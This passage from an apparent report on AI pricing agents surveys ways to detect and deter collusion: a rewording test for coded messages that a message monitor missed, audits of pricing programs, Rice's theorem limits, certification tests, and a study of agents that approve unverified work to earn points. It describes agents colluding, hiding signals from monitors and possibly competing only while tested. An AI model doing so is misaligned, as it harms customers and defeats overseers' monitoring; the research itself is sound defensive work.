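| Shared bonus | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, plan stated openly | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
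| Shared bonus and code, plan also stated openly | 0.48 if they agreed, 0.53 if they conflicted | 9 of 10 |

The rewording test distinguished the markets with a code from those without one, but the message monitor did not. When given only the first seller's messages, the monitor flagged none of the 50 markets.

Some of the nine alarms in markets labeled as free of collusion may have been correct. Sellers in those markets had no instruction to collude, but some openly discussed price floors anyway, which many people would call collusion.

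The rewording test detects the use of a code, which is only one way to collude. It found nothing in markets where two sellers merely shared a bonus. It would also miss a code based on meaning, such as one in which a remark about demand meant "keep your price" and a remark about delivery meant "lower it", because rewording leaves the topic unchanged. If the code came from something all copies of the model had learned in training, the outsider might react to it too, which would shrink the gap. A harmless abbreviation that only two agents know could cause a false alarm.

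The evidence comes from one model in one simulated market, where the researcher gave the agents a code. The agents didn't know about the test, and a partner that knew about it could ignore the code whenever a message seemed out of place. Like the sentinel test, this test works only if the monitor can rerun the recipient.

### Running a pricing program on chosen inputs

An auditor can test whether a pricing program would punish a price cut without waiting for one to happen. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, proposes making certain pricing algorithms illegal in themselves. An authority could read a program's code or feed it invented market data and observe the prices it chooses. Like Calvano and his colleagues, Harrington defines collusion by its scheme of rewards and punishments. An authority can uncover that scheme in a program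 with these methods, whereas it exists only in people's heads when they set prices themselves.

In the earlier pricing example, two firms each charge 5.33 when they compete and 7.50 when they collude. The auditor gives one firm's program two price histories. In the first, the rival has always charged 7.50. The second is the same except that the rival charged 5.88 five rounds ago. A competitive program that predicts the rival will charge 7.50 again will choose 5.88 in both cases, since that is its most profitable price. Even if it predicts another cut because of the earlier one, it will charge at least 5.47. The collusive strategy described earlier charges 7.50 after the first history and 5.33 after the second.

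The test needs this second history because competitive sellers also cut their prices when a rival becomes cheaper, so a cut in response to a rival's current price proves little. Punishment is easier to identify when the rival has already returned to the high price.

In a laboratory, the auditor also chooses the costs and demand, so it doesn't have to guess them. Having to guess them defeats many audits of market data. A court can hardly order a manager to ignore competitors' reactions, but it could order a company to change its software.

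Harrington suggests judging a ban by its likelihood ratio, the probability that it covers a collusive program divided by the probability that it covers a competitive one. If a test flags 80% of collusive programs and 2% of competitive ones, the ratio is 40. Even so, most alarms will be false if fewer than one program in 41 is collusive.

Nobody yet knows which programs to ban. Harrington proposes simulating markets in which some learning programs end up colluding and others don't, looking for properties that only the collusive ones have, and then repeating the simulations with those properties forbidden. One candidate for a ban is a rule that matches a rival's price. He doesn't recommend the simpler option of banning every program that uses rivals' past prices, because those prices also help a seller estimate demand.

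Many programs also keep learning, so the version tested in the laboratory may differ from the one that set the suspicious prices. An authority could require sellers to save old versions, much as a regret audit requires them to record the probability of each price.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No automatic test that examines code can correctly determine, for every possible pricing program, whether the program ever punishes a price cut. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to every property of what a program does, except those that all programs have or that none has.

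This applies to collusion because a pricing program can compete honestly while running an unrelated program in the background, one step per round, and start punishing price cuts only once that program finishes. An auditor that could always tell whether a pricing program will ever punish a price cut could also tell whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do this.

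The theorem holds no matter how much time or computing power the auditor has, even if P equals NP. But it only rules out a method that works for all programs over an unlimited future, so it doesn't prevent an auditor from checking a particular program for a limited number of rounds.

The time needed to test every possible input depends on how many past rounds of prices the program uses. With two sellers and 19 possible prices, a program that uses only the last round has 361 possible inputs, which a computer can test almost instantly. If it uses the last five rounds, there are about 6 trillion, which would take 71 days at a million tests per second. With ten rounds, it would take more than a trillion years.

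The auditor can test a random sample instead. If a program punishes price cuts after at least 1% of possible histories, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of catching it. A program that punishes them only after one rare sequence of prices would almost certainly pass, even though its owner could arrange for that sequence to occur in the real market. With a language model, the auditor must also repeat each test, because the model may give different answers to the same input.

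An authority can get around the theorem by approving only programs that are simple enough to check completely. It can easily verify, for example, that a program never receives its competitors' prices. Sellers would then have to give up more complicated programs, including some that would have competed honestly.

### Certificates for AI agents

An authority could require a program to be tested before anyone uses it, rather than after prices look suspicious. Riemer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* that AI agents that reason in text should need a certificate before they may make market decisions. The certificate would depend on how the agents set prices in simulations, because neither their instructions nor their reasoning reliably shows whether they will collude.

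Their main experiments used a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in a market with two sellers. The last column below shows how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%):

| Treatment | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | 0% |
| Monopoly benchmark | $1.93 | 100% |
| Told to maximise profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| Also told to avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
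| Fined by another copy of the model | $1.64 | 39% |
| Internal activity steered towards competition | $1.49 | 1% |

Telling the agents to avoid collusion made things worse for customers. Prices rose so much that the sellers also lost business and earned less, which looks more like confusion than collusion. A similar prompt worked better with GPT-5.4, so this failure may be specific to small models.

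Steering was more effective. The researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on agents' reasoning that led to more competition and on reasoning that led to more collusion, then added it to the activations while the model was writing. Steering in the opposite direction raised the profit gain to 78%. Yet when the same small model read the agents' reasoning, its average estimate of the probability of collusion stayed between 32% and 34%. Six other models used as judges didn't detect the change either.

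Riemer and colleagues say the authority should keep its test markets secret and replace them often, so that developers can't train agents to pass. An agent would face copies of itself as well as opponents known to compete or collude. To pass, it would have to set sensible prices near the competitive level, since low profits alone could mean that it prices badly. Changing its prompt or training would void the certificate.

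That last rule could make certification expensive, because companies often change their prompts. A broader certificate covering many products and prompts would be cheaper, but it would provide less information about how the agent behaves in any one of them.

Testing every combination of agents is also impractical. A model that competes with one opponent may collude with another, and a hundred certified models form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 trios. A test can also be too short to reveal collusion. The experiments by Riemer and colleagues lasted 300 rounds, which would have been too few for most of the four-seller markets described earlier to reach sustained collusion.

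An agent that recognises the test could compete during it and collude afterwards. Riemer and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cars, which reduced their emissions only when they detected a laboratory test. They suggest activation probes to check whether the agent thinks it is being tested, although these can have the same weaknesses as probes for collusion.

Some critics object to certifying AI agents at all, because simulated markets leave out much of what happens in real ones and because certification would hold AI agents to a stricter standard than people, who may legally follow a competitor's price rise. Riemer and colleagues reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people only because it is unstable and hard to prove, and that AI agents make such collusion much easier. The experiments with five sellers suggest that it isn't always easy for AI agents either, so the case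 for certification is probably strongest in markets with two or three sellers.

### Changing the conditions that help colluders

*Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* adapts methods that institutions use against human colluders. An operator can fine agents by reducing their reward, take away their tools or communication channels, or exclude them, and it can offer leniency to agents that report their partners. It can also hide bids from other bidders, delay information about prices, use different models for different agents, and regularly change which agents work together.

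Penalties only work if the operator can detect collusion and attribute it to particular agents. They are also easy to escape, because a developer can retrain a banned agent slightly and release it under a new name. Changing the environment doesn't require the operator to know who is colluding, but it can interfere with useful cooperation. For example, limiting messages between agents makes it harder for them to plan a cartel, but also to do their work.

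Some of these methods, such as regularly renaming agents or delaying price data, can hinder outside monitors as well as colluders, as in the transparency paradox.

The economist Banerjee suggested in 2023 that an authority should guarantee the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, paying only if the other sellers retaliate with cuts of their own. The threat of retaliation then no longer deters sellers from undercutting a cartel. If the rule works as intended, the authority never pays. However, colluders might take turns cutting prices and retaliating to collect the money.

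### Removing the cause

Changing an agent's incentives or its partner may not stop collusion once it has started. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses a task from Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents check each other's work. Under the rules, an agent may approve the other's work only after reading the complete log. But each log has at least 2,000 characters and each message is limited to 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. Agents earn points for correct verdicts, and most of the work is fine, so approving it usually earns points.

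Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had approved each other's work in two episodes. He saved their histories at that point and resumed each one under different conditions, with 15 histories per model. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents broke the rule:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
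| Agents told that rewards have ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty for each violation, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories erased, rewards continue | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories erased, rewards ended | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent after the rewards had ended also stopped joint violations, but only because the newcomer followed the rule. The remaining agent still approved unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. When the rewards continued, many newcomers soon learned to do the same, even when they were based on a different model. Regularly changing partners could therefore spread the practice of approving unverified work.

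Once the rewards had ended, erasing the agents' memories stopped the collusion in every case, but it also removed any useful knowledge they had gained. Erasing only part of the memory usually left the collusion in place.

The most reliable solution was to lift the limit on messages so the agents could send complete logs. Cahyono then planted errors in one agent's work. The other agents, which had all been approving work they hadn't verified, now read the logs and approved only two of 135 faulty pieces. This solution required no monitor, penalty or memory loss.

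The intervention required knowing the cause, which was easy here because the researchers had built it into the task. The agents also had an unusually good reason to break the rule, since they couldn't do useful work without breaking it. In a market, agents usually collude because it is profitable, and an operator can't remove that incentive by repairing a message channel.

Intervening can make collusion less profitable, though. In the advertising auction, the three colluders pay $6 for a slot that would otherwise sell for $9. If the website set a minimum price of $8, collusion would cost it $1 per slot instead of $3, and it wouldn't need to find out who was colluding. But it would need a good idea of what its slots are worth, and a slot would go unsold whenever no company was willing to pay $8.
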